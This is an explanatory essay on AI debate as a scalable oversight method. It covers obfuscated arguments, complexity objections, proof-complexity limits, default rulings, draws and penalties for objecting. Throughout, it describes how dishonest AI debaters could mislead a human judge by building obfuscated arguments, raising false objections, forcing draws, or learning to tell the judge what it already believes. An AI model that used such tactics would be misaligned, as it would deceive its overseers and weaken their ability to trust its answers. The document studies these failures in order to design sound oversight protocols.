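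The second debate that a reader of their 2020 post suggested would also cover whether, if one of these steps were false, a debater as able as the arguer could find it in the time available. The arguer would have to describe a way of searching the steps, and the objector could attack that description.

This new debate can go wrong in the same way as the old one. A debater might give a long argument that flaws would be easy to find, and that argument might contain a mistake nobody can locate. The opponent would then have to raise a second complexity objection, which would need its own debate. A rule could prevent this by allowing only one debate about complexity and requiring each side's case in it to be short enough for the judge to check completely. Under that rule, the judge would sometimes reject a correct claim about how hard flaws are to find because the case for it was too long.

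The other difficulty, which Barnes explained to Filan, is with claims that rest on experience. The usual way to debate such a claim would be to say how well a rule of thumb worked on each half of the training examples. The opponent would challenge one half, and the debate would continue down to a single example. But the debaters won't remember how the rule did on every example, so neither can tell which half to challenge. The honest debater would have to guess, just as when facing an obfuscated argument.

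Barnes and Christiano hoped that another method, imitative generalisation, might eventually fill this gap. It would go through the training data once and produce a written record of what can be learned from it, which people could consult with help from AI systems. The record would have to be understandable to people and in a form that a computer could improve efficiently. In 2021 Barnes did not think anyone had a version that would work.

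A judge could also directly test a claim about how much work it takes to find a flaw. Someone could take a sound argument of the same kind, change one step to make it false, and see whether a debater finds the change. Repeating this with many arguments would give an estimate that does not depend on anyone's memory. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because a deliberately altered step may be much easier to notice than a flaw in an obfuscated argument, which a dishonest debater builds from claims that neither side can settle.

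### What proof complexity says about short checks

A judge probably can't avoid these problems by using a general procedure to decide whether an argument has a short check. Results in proof complexity, the mathematical study of how long proofs have to be, suggest that no efficient procedure exists.

Many of these results concern a simple proof system called Resolution, which most modern programs for solving logic puzzles use. It works on formulas made of clauses, such as "x or y", where each variable is true or false. From "A or x" and "B or not x", it derives "A or B". A refutation is a series of such steps that ends in a contradiction. For example, take the clauses "x or y", "not x" and "not y". The first two give "y", which contradicts the third, so no choice of values makes all three true. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all its clauses true. Every unsatisfiable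 formula has a refutation, but with 30 variables it may take up to two billion steps.

Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that have a short refutation from formulas that have none even close to that short. A refutation counts as short if its length is at most a fixed power of the formula's length. An efficient procedure for telling the two kinds of formula apart would solve every problem in NP efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that no such procedure exists. Krajíček and Pudlák had already shown that, if RSA encryption is secure, no efficient procedure can find nearly shortest proofs in Extended Frege, a stronger proof system than Resolution.

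An objector may find it just as hard to prove that no short refutation exists. *Resolution Lower Bounds for Refutation Statements* (Garlík, 2019) shows that, for every unsatisfiable formula, any Resolution proof that the formula has no short refutation must be exponentially long. Stronger systems can prove some such statements briefly, but not all of them. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (Arteche, Atserias and colleagues, 2025) constructs formulas that need exponentially long refutations, although the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove that they need even moderately long ones.

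Even a correct proof that no short refutation exists can leave the main question open. In a debate about the claim "this formula is unsatisfiable", the claim would be true if the formula had only long refutations, and false if the formula were satisfiable and so had none.

Arteche and colleagues asked whether someone given the proof can tell which case applies. If the proof is short and uses only Resolution, an efficient algorithm can extract values that satisfy the formula, so the claim is false. If the proof uses Extended Frege, telling which case applies is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains NP-hard, in a slightly weaker sense, for much more limited proof systems. A judge could therefore have conclusive proof that no short refutation supports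 a claim and still not know whether the claim is true.

The theorems apply only loosely to debate. They are about whether short proofs exist and how to find them, whereas an objector usually claims there is a flaw in an argument already given. Anyone can find a mistake in a written Resolution refutation by checking its lines in order. Finding one in an obfuscated argument is harder because nobody writes the argument out in full. The theorems also describe the hardest cases, often formulas that mathematicians built to be hard, and ordinary arguments may be easier.

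A judge needs only good evidence that an argument is too complex to check, not proof. Banks and governments rely on factoring large numbers being hard, which nobody has proved, because many capable people have tried and failed to find a fast method. The theorems make a general procedure unlikely, but a judge can still reach a sensible estimate in a particular case.

### How an arguer can defeat the objection

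An arguer who can produce a short check doesn't need any of these estimates, because one way of checking an argument is enough to show that it can be checked. To show that it can't, an objector would have to rule out every possible way, so the judge has a practical reason to question the arguer first.

Suppose a debater gives a long argument that some number is not prime, and the opponent objects that the argument is too complex to check. The debater can answer by naming two factors. The judge can then check the conclusion by multiplying them, however hard it would have been to find a mistake in the original argument. In the pipe debate, the arguer could replace the 200 steps with five that the judge can check directly. The replacement has to support the whole conclusion. Showing that ten of the original 200 steps are true would be no better than a small random check.

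A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge understands, so that the honest debater could quote any passage that was contradictory or unsupported. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write out in full.

An arguer's failure to produce a short check is weaker evidence than success would be. The theorem of Atserias and Müller implies that a short proof can exist even when there is no efficient way to discover that it exists. An honest debater whose true answer has a short proof may therefore fail to find it and lose to a complexity objection.

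## Which answer wins when the objection is upheld

If a debater gives a 200-step argument that a number is not prime, and the judge disregards it as too complex to check, the conclusion may still be true. Often the judge can decide from the remaining arguments, as in the pipe debate, where the short argument about perpetual motion survives. If neither side's remaining arguments settle the question, the judge needs another rule.

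A rule can easily end up treating a conclusion as false because the argument for it was rejected. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one copy of a Gemini model solve maths problems and another copy criticise the solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each final answer was correct. They also told the judge to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. This rule guards against invented theorems, but it also counts a correct answer as incorrect if the solution uses a real theorem without proving it.

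An argument that nobody can check may be weak evidence against its conclusion. Suppose dishonest debaters can always produce such an argument for a false answer, while honest debaters need one for only half of true answers and have a shorter argument for the rest. A judge who sees an uncheckable argument should then lower the probability that the answer is true from 50% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 33%. If every true answer to this kind of question needs an uncheckable argument, the judge should stay at 50%.

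### Five default rulings compared

Suppose a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and the judge has upheld an objection that leaves the question open. Let p be the probability the judge gave the arguer's answer before the debate.

| Default ruling | Arguer's score | Objector's score | Behaviour it rewards in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objector's answer wins | −1 | +1 | Objecting to every long argument |
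| The side assigned the burden in advance loses | −1 with the burden, +1 without it | The opposite | Creating doubt, for the side without the burden |
| The judge returns to the prior probability | 2p − 1 | 1 − 2p | Giving answers the judge already finds plausible |
| The cautious or status quo answer stands | +1 if defending that answer, otherwise −1 | The opposite | Defending inaction, and disputing which answer is cautious |
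| Nobody wins | 0 | 0 | Forcing a draw when losing |

Giving the win to the objector protects an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument. But the objector doesn't have to support their own answer, so a dishonest debater could give any answer, wait for the honest debater to make a long case, and then object.

If the burden is assigned in advance, the side that has it can't win by creating doubt, though the other side still can. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the burden is on the solver. The judge votes eight times, the solver's score is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. In one version of the instructions, a critic who can't find a mistake is told not to call the solution correct, but to tell the judge which part to examine most closely. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won almost every debate.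 Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long messages, so it isn't evidence against the burden rule. They restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words.

Returning to the prior penalizes debaters for defending surprising truths, even though it seems fair to treat the argument as if nobody had made it. If the judge gave the true answer a 20% chance before the debate, the debater defending it scores −0.6 and the opponent scores +0.6. Over many debates, a system would learn to say what the judge already believes whenever the truth needs a long argument. Training on people's ratings has the same weakness, which debate was supposed to fix.

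A cautious default depends on what each answer would lead people to do, so it can favour either the arguer or the objector. If caution decides close cases, each side will also argue that its own answer is the safe one. Barnes told Filan that debates tend to drift towards the consequences of the judge's choice, because a debater is ultimately trying to persuade someone to act.

### "Is this program free of a backdoor?"

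A backdoor is a hidden way into a program, such as a secret password that its author built in. A debater who says there is one can prove it by giving the judge the password to try, but a debater who says there is none has to account for the whole program, which may be 100,000 lines long.

If someone produces a working password, the default doesn't matter. Suppose instead that one debater argues at length that the program is clean, the other objects that the argument is too complex for anyone to find a flaw in it within the debate, and the judge upholds the objection. The program may be clean, in which case the objector is dishonest. Or both debaters, having seen thousands of programs, may sense a backdoor that is there but that neither can locate.

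The judge can hardly tell these situations apart. According to Barnes and Christiano, any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost any step in the dishonest one. The length of the argument doesn't help either, because even an honest debater needs a long argument to show that a program is clean. A fixed default therefore gives the same ruling in both situations. The table is for a judge who initially put the probability of a backdoor in the program at 2%.

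| Default ruling | The program is clean | It has a backdoor nobody can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The objector's answer wins | Wrong | Right |
| The debater who says "clean" has the burden | Wrong | Right |
| The debater who alleges a backdoor has the burden | Right | Wrong |
| The judge returns to the prior | 98% confidence in the right answer | 98% confidence in the wrong answer |
| The cautious answer stands, and nobody runs the program | Wrong | Right |
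| Nobody wins | Undecided | Undecided |

No default gives the right ruling in both columns, so choosing one means choosing which mistake to risk.

The wording of the question can accidentally determine which answer wins. Suppose the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever answers "yes", much as policy debate puts it on the team defending the proposition. If the question is "Is this program free of a backdoor?", the debater who says the program is clean has the burden and loses when the objection is upheld. If the question is "Does this program contain a backdoor?", the other debater has the burden, so the debater who says the program is clean wins with the same argument. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the burden according to what each answer claims, before anyone words the question.

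Upholding the objection undermines the main reason to put the burden of proof on the accuser. The accuser needs only one piece of evidence, so if a capable accuser finds nothing, there is probably no backdoor. But this reasoning requires that the accuser would have found a backdoor if there were one, and by upholding the objection the judge has decided that this is unlikely.

### When both objections succeed

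The accuser's argument may also be long. Suppose it is an analysis of six months of network traffic that supposedly shows the program leaks data. The other debater objects that the analysis is too complex to check, and the judge upholds that objection too.

If the default is that the objector's answer wins, and both debaters' objections are upheld, then both answers win. The judge could favour whoever objected first, but then each debater would rush to object before the other had finished arguing. The other four defaults still give a ruling, but it was fixed before the debate began, so the arguments don't affect it. A system that chooses its own answer would learn to pick whichever one the default favours.

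The judge may not need a default if both sides have some short evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went along with higher productivity. Of the 40 increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician has no time to study them all. Each economist can easily find a few good examples, so the politician learns little from the examples alone.

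One of their solutions is to announce a random ranking of everything the economists might submit, and to favour whoever submits the higher-ranked item. In a simplified version where each economist submits one example, the economist with 32 of the 40 examples has an 80% chance of holding the top-ranked one. The judge can therefore usually tell which side has more evidence without reading most of it. This wouldn't help with the backdoor, because one working password outweighs any number of clean files. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no efficient general method for finding one is known.

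### Debates that may go undecided

Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham adopted a form of the last default in a 2023 research agenda for Anthropic and New York University. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes its main features. Two debaters argue for opposite answers in an ordinary conversation with the judge, who considers the whole argument rather than one path through a tree. If neither side makes a complete and convincing case, the debate can end undecided, which Bowman and Lanham intended as a guard against obfuscated arguments. No debater has to object first, so in effect both sides carry the burden from the start.

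Ansh Radhakrishnan, who led Anthropic's experiments, gave the reasoning in a comment on the update. If the judge can abstain, a dishonest debater wins only if the honest debater fails to rebut the dishonest arguments and the judge finds those arguments sufficient and the honest ones insufficient. Radhakrishnan conceded that the option to abstain also makes the honest debater's job significantly harder. That seemed acceptable because debate already assumes that honesty has a built-in advantage. But an obfuscated argument takes away much of this advantage, and an honest debater whose own case is long will often get no more than a draw. The first experiments left out the option to abstain for simplicity.

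Bowman (2023) described the aim in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* as precision over recall. Precision is the share of the judge's rulings that are right, and recall is the share of all questions that the judge answers correctly. A judge who rules on all 100 questions in a set and gets 80 right has 80% precision and 80% recall. A stricter judge who rules on only 40 of them and gets 39 right has 97.5% precision and 39% recall. Bowman would prefer the second judge. A model's proposal of molecules for treating a new disease is of little use if nobody knows whether to trust it.

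Under Bowman's scheme, a judge should stay at 50–50 even when one debater has argued much better than the other, unless that debater has given fully satisfactory evidence. An audience member asked what would happen if one AI system made a plausible but mistaken case and the other missed the mistake. Bowman replied that the judge has to verify the evidence and the logic, and that a winning case will often be close to a proof. This protects the judge when the opponent can't find a flaw, but it gives up the original hope of settling a huge argument by checking one small part. Bowman accepted that "we're stuck" if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

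The option to abstain restores some of debate's theoretical power. If each debater makes one statement and the judge must then choose a winner, the judge may choose whoever sounds better when neither has proved anything. A judge who can say "I don't know", and who then gives both debaters the same score, can name a winner only when one of them has given a proof. One round is then enough to establish any "yes" answer in NP, where proofs are quick to check, as long as a debater can find the proof. The backdoor password works like such a proof. No comparable proof exists for a clean program, so the debate about it stays undecided.

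This is much less than the PSPACE of the original theory, and it assumes that the judge checks proofs reliably. A judge who accepts confident nonsense gains little from being allowed to abstain. Bowman suspected that careful judges could learn to resist any particular fallacy after enough corrections, but said that people shouldn't rely on debate if some weaknesses were too deep to train away.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has a similar option. A language model judges each challenge and reply, and can decide for either side or return "unresolved".

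### Why forced draws are a problem

Barnes was much less comfortable with draws and told Filan that the OpenAI team worried as much about a dishonest debater who could force a draw as about one who could win: "if your debates just draw all the time, this is unusable". Suppose a dishonest debater forces a draw in a fraction f of debates and loses the others. The honest debater then averages 1 − f points and the dishonest one −(1 − f), a difference of 2(1 − f). With no draws the difference is 2 points, but if 95% of debates are draws, it is only 0.1. Training still favours honesty slightly, but small errors by the judge could outweigh the difference.

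Bowman and Barnes worried about different stages of the process. Someone reading the result of a single debate is better off with "undecided" than with a confident wrong answer. But training needs many debates in which honest and dishonest play earn different scores.

The OpenAI team tried to prevent forced draws by deducting a few points from a debater for choosing where the debate went next. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was could recover the points by winning, while a dishonest debater with no flaw to find would only lose them. This works less well for complexity objections, because an honest objector doesn't know where the flaw is either.

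Suppose that objecting costs c points whatever the ruling, that an upheld objection leads to a draw, and that the objector would otherwise lose. If the judge upholds the objection with probability u, the objector's expected score is

−c − (1 − u) = −1 + (u − c).

A debater who would otherwise lose should object whenever the chance that the objection succeeds, u, is greater than the charge for objecting, c. With a charge of 0.3, a dishonest debater whose objections succeed 20% of the time should stay quiet, and an honest one whose objections succeed 70% of the time should object. If the judge can't tell good objections from bad ones, both debaters have the same chance of success, so any charge that discourages the dishonest debater also discourages the honest one.

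### When a cautious default is acceptable

People still have to decide what to do after an undecided debate. If they leave the program switched off, a dishonest debater who falsely claims the program has a backdoor succeeds by forcing a draw, even though both debaters score zero. Researchers therefore need to choose a default for the debaters' scores and a default for the action that follows, and the two can differ.

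For the action, the question is what each mistake would cost. Heckett and Conitzer assess a rule in this way. The judge announces it in advance, and its error is the expected loss from picking the wrong side, with costly mistakes counting for more. Let q be the probability of a backdoor once the judge has disregarded the long arguments, M the cost of running a program that has one, and B the cost of blocking a clean program. Blocking is the better choice when

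q × M > (1 − q) × B.

With q at 2%, blocking is the better choice only if a break-in would cost more than 49 times as much as a needless block. If a break-in would cost $1 million and a day's delay $1,000, blocking is clearly better. Now suppose the program is an urgent hospital update that closes a security hole criminals are already using, and a delay would cost $100,000. A break-in would then cost only ten times as much as the delay, so the hospital should install the update despite the unresolved objection.

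This calculation requires a well-calibrated judge, so that about 2% of the programs given a 2% risk of having a backdoor actually have one. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, sets a similar goal of making judges calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes on questions they could not otherwise judge.

A cautious default is easiest to defend when people rarely use debate and a single mistake could be disastrous. Bowman expected to use debate in roughly this way, as a last resort for verifying that a system is safe, with a small group of heavily trained judges. Radhakrishnan saw debate mainly as a method for low-stakes work, where average performance matters, and thought abstaining was less important there. In such work no single error does much harm, but the harm from blocking useful actions adds up over thousands of decisions.

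*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* depends on a related condition, that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at its remaining error rate. A cautious default helps meet this condition only if wrongly refusing to act is acceptable. It might not be for the hospital, because the old version has a known hole. The new version may have a backdoor, so neither choice is obviously the cautious one.

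## Whether true answers that need long arguments can still win

Whatever the default, an argument that the judge rules too complex to check gives its conclusion no support. The rule is meant to have this effect on obfuscated arguments. But if the argument is sound and the honest debater has no shorter one, a true answer loses its only support.

The case against the rule runs as follows:

1. Some true answers have only long, conjunctive arguments, which fail if a single step is false.
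2. A dishonest debater can raise a complexity objection against these arguments, just as an honest debater can against obfuscated ones.
3. The judge can't tell the two situations apart.
4. The judge must therefore uphold both objections, and these true answers fail, or reject both, and obfuscated arguments succeed.

The conclusion follows if the first three claims all hold for the same question. The harm from the rule depends on how often that happens.

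### How long honest arguments are

The best evidence that some true answers need long arguments is the two honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for their physics puzzles. Both were already long when only partly expanded. The debaters also disagreed very little about any single leaf. At most, one debater rated a leaf about 100% likely and the other rated it 96% likely.

A dishonest debater can therefore attack such an argument without calling any step false, because small doubts add up over many steps.

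A gap this small is also hard to judge. Suppose debaters receive logarithmic scores, and the honest debater gives a leaf a 99.9% chance of being true while the dishonest one gives it 96%. The honest debater scores 0.06 points more than the opponent if the leaf is true, and 5.3 points less if it is false. The honest debater can therefore expect to outscore the opponent only if the judge is about 99% sure of the leaf. Barnes and Christiano said judges often needed that level of confidence.

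Two partial trees can't show how common such questions are. Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles without a simple, decisive argument for the right answer, so the puzzles they chose were likely to need long arguments. A long tree also doesn't prove that no shorter argument exists. The pipe puzzle had a short argument, about perpetual motion, and someone might find one for the iceberg puzzle too.

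Barnes and Christiano nevertheless thought the problem was widespread. They argued that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but can much less often write a case for it that a layperson could check step by step, because the experts' reasoning relies on concepts the layperson lacks.

### The same objection from either side

Barnes and Christiano use the debate about RSA-2048 to show how alike the two situations can look. Each debater says the other's argument contains a false step but can't say which, and the judge sees a difference only if the debate happens to reach a false step.

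The judge could probably verify every step of the honest argument in this example, because the proof is short. The symmetry is a problem when both arguments are long.

Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but it doesn't solve the problem of false objections to long arguments, because a debater can consistently say "there is a mistake somewhere" whether or not there is one.

The limit that Li and colleagues prove for judges who only check leaves shows how much the symmetry costs. Let c be the chance that the judge accepts a true argument, and s the chance that the judge rejects a false one. If the argument has N leaves, all of which must be true, and the judge checks m of them, then for the false argument that is hardest for that judge

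c + s ≤ 1 + m/N.

If a judge can check 100 of an argument's 1,024 leaves, the share of true arguments accepted and the share of false arguments rejected add up to at most about 1.10. A judge who rejects 95% of false arguments can therefore accept at most 15% of true ones. To be right 95% of the time about both, the judge would have to check at least 922 leaves. A default ruling can't raise this limit, because it only affects how the judge's errors are divided between true and false arguments.

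A judge can do better with other evidence about how easy flaws are to find. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why an honest arguer might fail to provide it. Perhaps a flaw would have been impossible to find. Perhaps the arguer doesn't know whether the opponent could have found one. Or perhaps the arguer knows, but only from an intuition built on many examples, and can't explain it to the judge.

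If the opponent really could not have found a flaw in the argument, even if there were one, the objection is correct even though the answer is true, and only a different argument can help. In the other cases, the opponent may have been able to find any flaw, but the judge rejects a good argument for lack of evidence that they could. A better way of providing that evidence would let the argument succeed.

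### How four kinds of true answer fare

Not every true answer is at risk when a dishonest debater objects that the argument for it is too complex. The table shows what happens after this objection.

| How the honest debater can support the answer | Example | Likely result of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| With a short proof | A number is not prime, and the debater knows two factors | It fails once the debater gives the factors |
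| With a long, robust argument | Two-thirds of the papers on a subject support a claim | It fails, because random checks would expose a false claim |
| With a long, conjunctive argument | The iceberg puzzle | It succeeds unless the debater can show that an opponent would have found a flaw |
| Only from trained intuition | A program resembles others that had backdoors | The debater has nothing to defend, or must build a long argument |

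In the example about papers, a robust argument survives because each random check has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false claim. Ten checks would all miss a false claim only about 6% of the time, so a judge who started at 50% and saw ten clean checks should be about 95% confident that the claim is true, and has little reason to uphold the objection. This advantage weakens when robust claims rest on many levels of other robust claims, because an error can escape detection at each level.

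Some long arguments in which every step must hold can still win. An honest debater will defeat the objection that the argument is too complex to check by convincing the judge that a trained reader would find any false step, as one often would in a mathematical proof.

Knowledge from intuition is the hardest to defend in a debate. Barnes and colleagues met a simple version of this problem with a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies. Videos clearly showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The team did not expect debate to work when a debater could only say that the evidence pointed one way. A judge could at least watch the slinky videos, but an AI system that has learned a pattern from millions of training examples may have nothing comparable to show.

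### Why limited debaters reach only MA

Barnes and Christiano became less hopeful about debate because it could no longer use long arguments. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate with optimal play could answer any question in PSPACE. The OpenAI team added cross-examination, which extended this result to NEXP, a class of questions whose "yes" answers may have exponentially long proofs.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected real systems to have. They hoped that AI systems would represent a problem cleverly enough to navigate a huge tree anyway, and would unpack for the judge only the parts that mattered.

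Obfuscated arguments undermined this hope. Without a clever way to find flaws, the judge can trust only arguments that are robust or short enough to write out in full. If the debaters can write an argument out, a model trained to imitate the judge can read every line, so an elaborate debate is unnecessary.

This amounts to one party writing a proof and another checking it, as in the complexity class MA. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions about problems in MA.

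This still covers arguments far too long for a person to check. At one minute per step, a million-step argument would take someone more than eight years of full-time work. Barnes thought that having debaters write out their arguments in full was close to how people would run debate in practice.

The limit matters because a short computation for an AI system can be a very long one for a person. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that anything an AI system computes should have a version that a human can check, with only polynomially more steps. Complexity theory counts that growth as modest, but if the number of steps is cubed, 10,000 steps for the AI system become a trillion for the human judge, and the written argument is too long to produce.

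Under the OpenAI team's rules, a false answer could win with an argument that nobody could check. Under the complexity rule, the default ruling decides such cases instead. The rule doesn't let a judge trust any arguments that they couldn't trust before.

Researchers call a protocol sound if wrong answers cannot win, and complete if an honest debater with a right answer can win. If an upheld objection leaves the debate undecided, the rule makes debate more sound but less complete. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accepts a similar tradeoff, since the protocol it relies on gives no answer to questions it can't handle. This avoids false answers but makes the protocol less useful. Having the debate default to "no" after an upheld objection is riskier, because a wrong "no" can then win.

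### A count of 100 questions

A simple count shows when the rule is worth having. Take 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 50 have the true answer "yes". Of those 50, 30 have a short argument and 20 need a long one. Make these assumptions:

- The judge rules correctly on short arguments.
- For each of the 50 questions whose true answer is "no", a dishonest debater can give an obfuscated argument for "yes".
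- Nobody can refute a long argument, whether it is sound or obfuscated.
- The answer "no" wins whenever the case for "yes" fails.
- Under the complexity rule, the opponent objects to every long argument and the judge always upholds the objection.

A judge who believes every unrefuted argument will answer "yes" to all 100 questions and get 50 right. A judge who follows the complexity rule will correctly answer the 50 "no" questions and the 30 "yes" questions that have short arguments, for a total of 80.

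In the next table, two of these numbers change: how many true "yes" answers need long arguments, and how many "no" questions have an obfuscated argument that a dishonest debater can use.

| "Yes" answers that need long arguments | "No" questions with an obfuscated argument | Right if the judge believes unrefuted arguments | Right under the complexity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
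| 20 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 5 | 95 | 80 |

The trusting judge gets one question wrong for every obfuscated argument, while the rule gets one wrong for every true answer that needs a long argument. The rule is therefore better when obfuscated arguments outnumber those answers, and worse when they are rarer.

Nobody has measured either number, so the bottom row could be realistic for some subjects. But training would probably increase the number of obfuscated arguments, because a system that learns to obfuscate will win more debates if the judge believes unrefuted arguments. By contrast, the number of true answers that need long arguments depends mostly on the questions.

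The total also doesn't show that all 20 of the rule's mistakes are on questions that need long arguments, which are the questions where people most need debate. A system trained with this default would learn to answer "no" to them even when it had worked out that the answer was "yes". If the judge left these debates undecided instead, 30 answers would be right, none would be wrong, and 70 questions would stay open.

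### When everyone objects

In the original count, the judge hears a complexity objection to all 70 long arguments. Twenty of them are sound and 50 are obfuscated, so a long argument has a 29% chance of being sound. The objection doesn't change this figure. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the objection = odds before × P(objection | sound) / P(objection | obfuscated).

If opponents always object, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. The judge is right to doubt long arguments in this example only because most of them are obfuscated. The judge could get the same 80 answers right by ruling against every long argument without hearing any objections.

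Objections would be informative if dishonest debaters sometimes chose not to object to sound arguments. Suppose they objected to only 10 of the 20 sound arguments, while honest debaters objected to all 50 obfuscated ones. An argument that received an objection would have a 17% chance of being sound, and one that received none would certainly be sound. The judge would get 90 questions right.

A dishonest debater has no reason to hold back if objecting carries no penalty. Barnes and colleagues noticed that, with ordinary objections, a dishonest debater who has a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success. They told judges to assume that an objection the opponent conceded was probably valid, but were fairly sure that this was the wrong inference. What a judge should infer depends on when debaters choose to object or concede, and those choices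 depend on what the judge will infer.

### Charging for objections

An obvious reply is to make debaters give up some of their score to object. The model for this is the OpenAI team's "recursion payment", which a debater makes to choose where the debate goes next. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses. If both will, one of them is selected at random to choose.

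An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can win back the points deducted for its choices, but one who can't find the flaw almost never will. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, each choice deducts 0.05 points, and the argument has ten levels, so a debater loses 0.5 points by reaching a leaf.

| Who pays to search | Chance of reaching a false leaf | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| An honest debater who knows where the flaw is | 100% | +0.5 |
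| An honest debater searching an obfuscated argument at random | 1 in 1,024 | −1.498 |
| A dishonest debater searching a sound argument | 0 | −1.5 |

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument does almost exactly as badly as a dishonest debater facing a sound one. Both would do better to accept a one-point loss than to keep giving up points, so the debate ends and the argument stands.

A complexity objection could carry its own penalty, since an honest objector can win the ruling without finding the flaw. But if the judge can't tell honest objections from dishonest ones, any penalty that deters dishonest objectors also deters honest ones. Cancelling the penalty after a successful objection doesn't help, because honest and dishonest objectors would benefit equally often.

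The penalty for objecting would have to depend on something that differs between honest and dishonest objections, such as whether the argument contains a flaw. Researchers could completely check one in 100 disputed arguments and penalize the objector if they found no flaw. A dishonest objector who turns a loss into a draw gains one point, so the penalty would have to be more than 100 points to deter it. An honest objector would have little to fear. This could make objections informative with about a hundredth of the work of checking every disputed argument. However, it requires arguments short enough to check completely, so it wouldn't take debate beyond the complexity class MA. Rare, enormous penalties might also make training unstable.

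Payments could also help the arguer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* discusses a recent experiment in which critics learned to save their best point for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. A commenter proposed letting either debater pay for another round. An arguer who met a complexity objection in the final turn could then pay for another round and offer a shorter argument.

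### Limiting the number of objections

Under a quota, a dishonest debater would save their objections for the true answers that need long arguments, so the quota would not ensure that debaters object only to arguments that deserve it.

Suppose each side in the original count may object to only 20 arguments. Honest debaters block 20 of the 50 obfuscated arguments, and the other 30 win. Dishonest debaters block all 20 of the long, sound arguments. The judge gets 50 questions right, made up of 20 "no" questions and the 30 "yes" questions with short arguments. This is no better than believing every unrefuted argument.

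A smaller quota gives the same total because, with ten objections each, honest debaters save ten right answers and dishonest debaters defeat ten others. A larger quota helps only because dishonest debaters run out of long, sound arguments to attack. With 50 objections each, the total is back to 80, the same as with no quota.

A limit of one objection per debate does even less, because one successful objection is enough to remove the argument.

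### Letting the arguer restructure the argument

The most promising reply is to let the honest debater find a better argument. Barnes and Christiano expected the honest side of the iceberg debate to lose if the judge had to rule on one particular node. To fix this, the debater would have had to rebuild that part of the case around all the forces on the iceberg, including its weight and its buoyancy in both water and air. A rule that allowed only one version would have penalized the honest debater for a poor first draft.

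Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest debater needs only one argument that survives their protocol, which rejects arguments that depend too delicately on individual steps. A debater who can support the same answer in several ways will lose with the delicate arguments but win with a robust one, so training should teach the system to look for robust arguments.

They give the example of a programmer defending a large change to software. A line-by-line argument that the code is correct fails if one line is wrong. The programmer could instead run many tests, so that the case still holds if a few of them prove less than they seem to. For mathematics, where a robust argument may not exist, they suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof may still be long and depend on every step being correct, but the judge no longer has to rely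 on the opponent to find any mistake.

Debate training might also help a system argue easily for more of what it knows. Barnes suggested to Filan that people often discard the reasoning behind their beliefs because they have had little use for it. Debate rewards a system for explaining itself, so the system might keep track of reasons it would otherwise lose. Nobody knows how many intuitions this would turn into arguments.

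An arguer who can't shorten the argument might instead show that debaters can settle steps of that kind. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting the objector test this by giving the arguer related problems whose answers only the objector knows. In the RSA-2048 debate, the dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor up to X. The objector could multiply two secret primes to make a similar number, then ask whether its smaller factor is above or below X. An arguer who had to guess would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten such questions right.

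An arguer who can answer them shows that an equally capable opponent could probably have found any false step. The judge then has a reason to reject the complexity objection and treat the opponent's failure to find one as evidence that the argument is sound. The 2024 post describes cases where this works and others where it doesn't.

Such a test is less useful for answers that rest on intuition. Suppose a debater senses that a program has a backdoor, and supports this by detecting 95 out of 100 backdoors that researchers have planted in other programs. The opponent, a copy of the same model, could do equally well on the test and still insist that this program is clean. The judge would know that both debaters can recognise backdoors, but not which of them is telling the truth about this program.

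## Formal debate protocols that put the burden on the arguer

A judge who rules on a complexity objection has to estimate how hard a flaw would be to find. Some formal debate protocols avoid this by changing the scoring rules. Under these rules, an honest critic can provably defeat a false argument without finding its flaw, but some true answers also lose.

### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the arguer write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras took this approach in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes out a computation in steps a person could check. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

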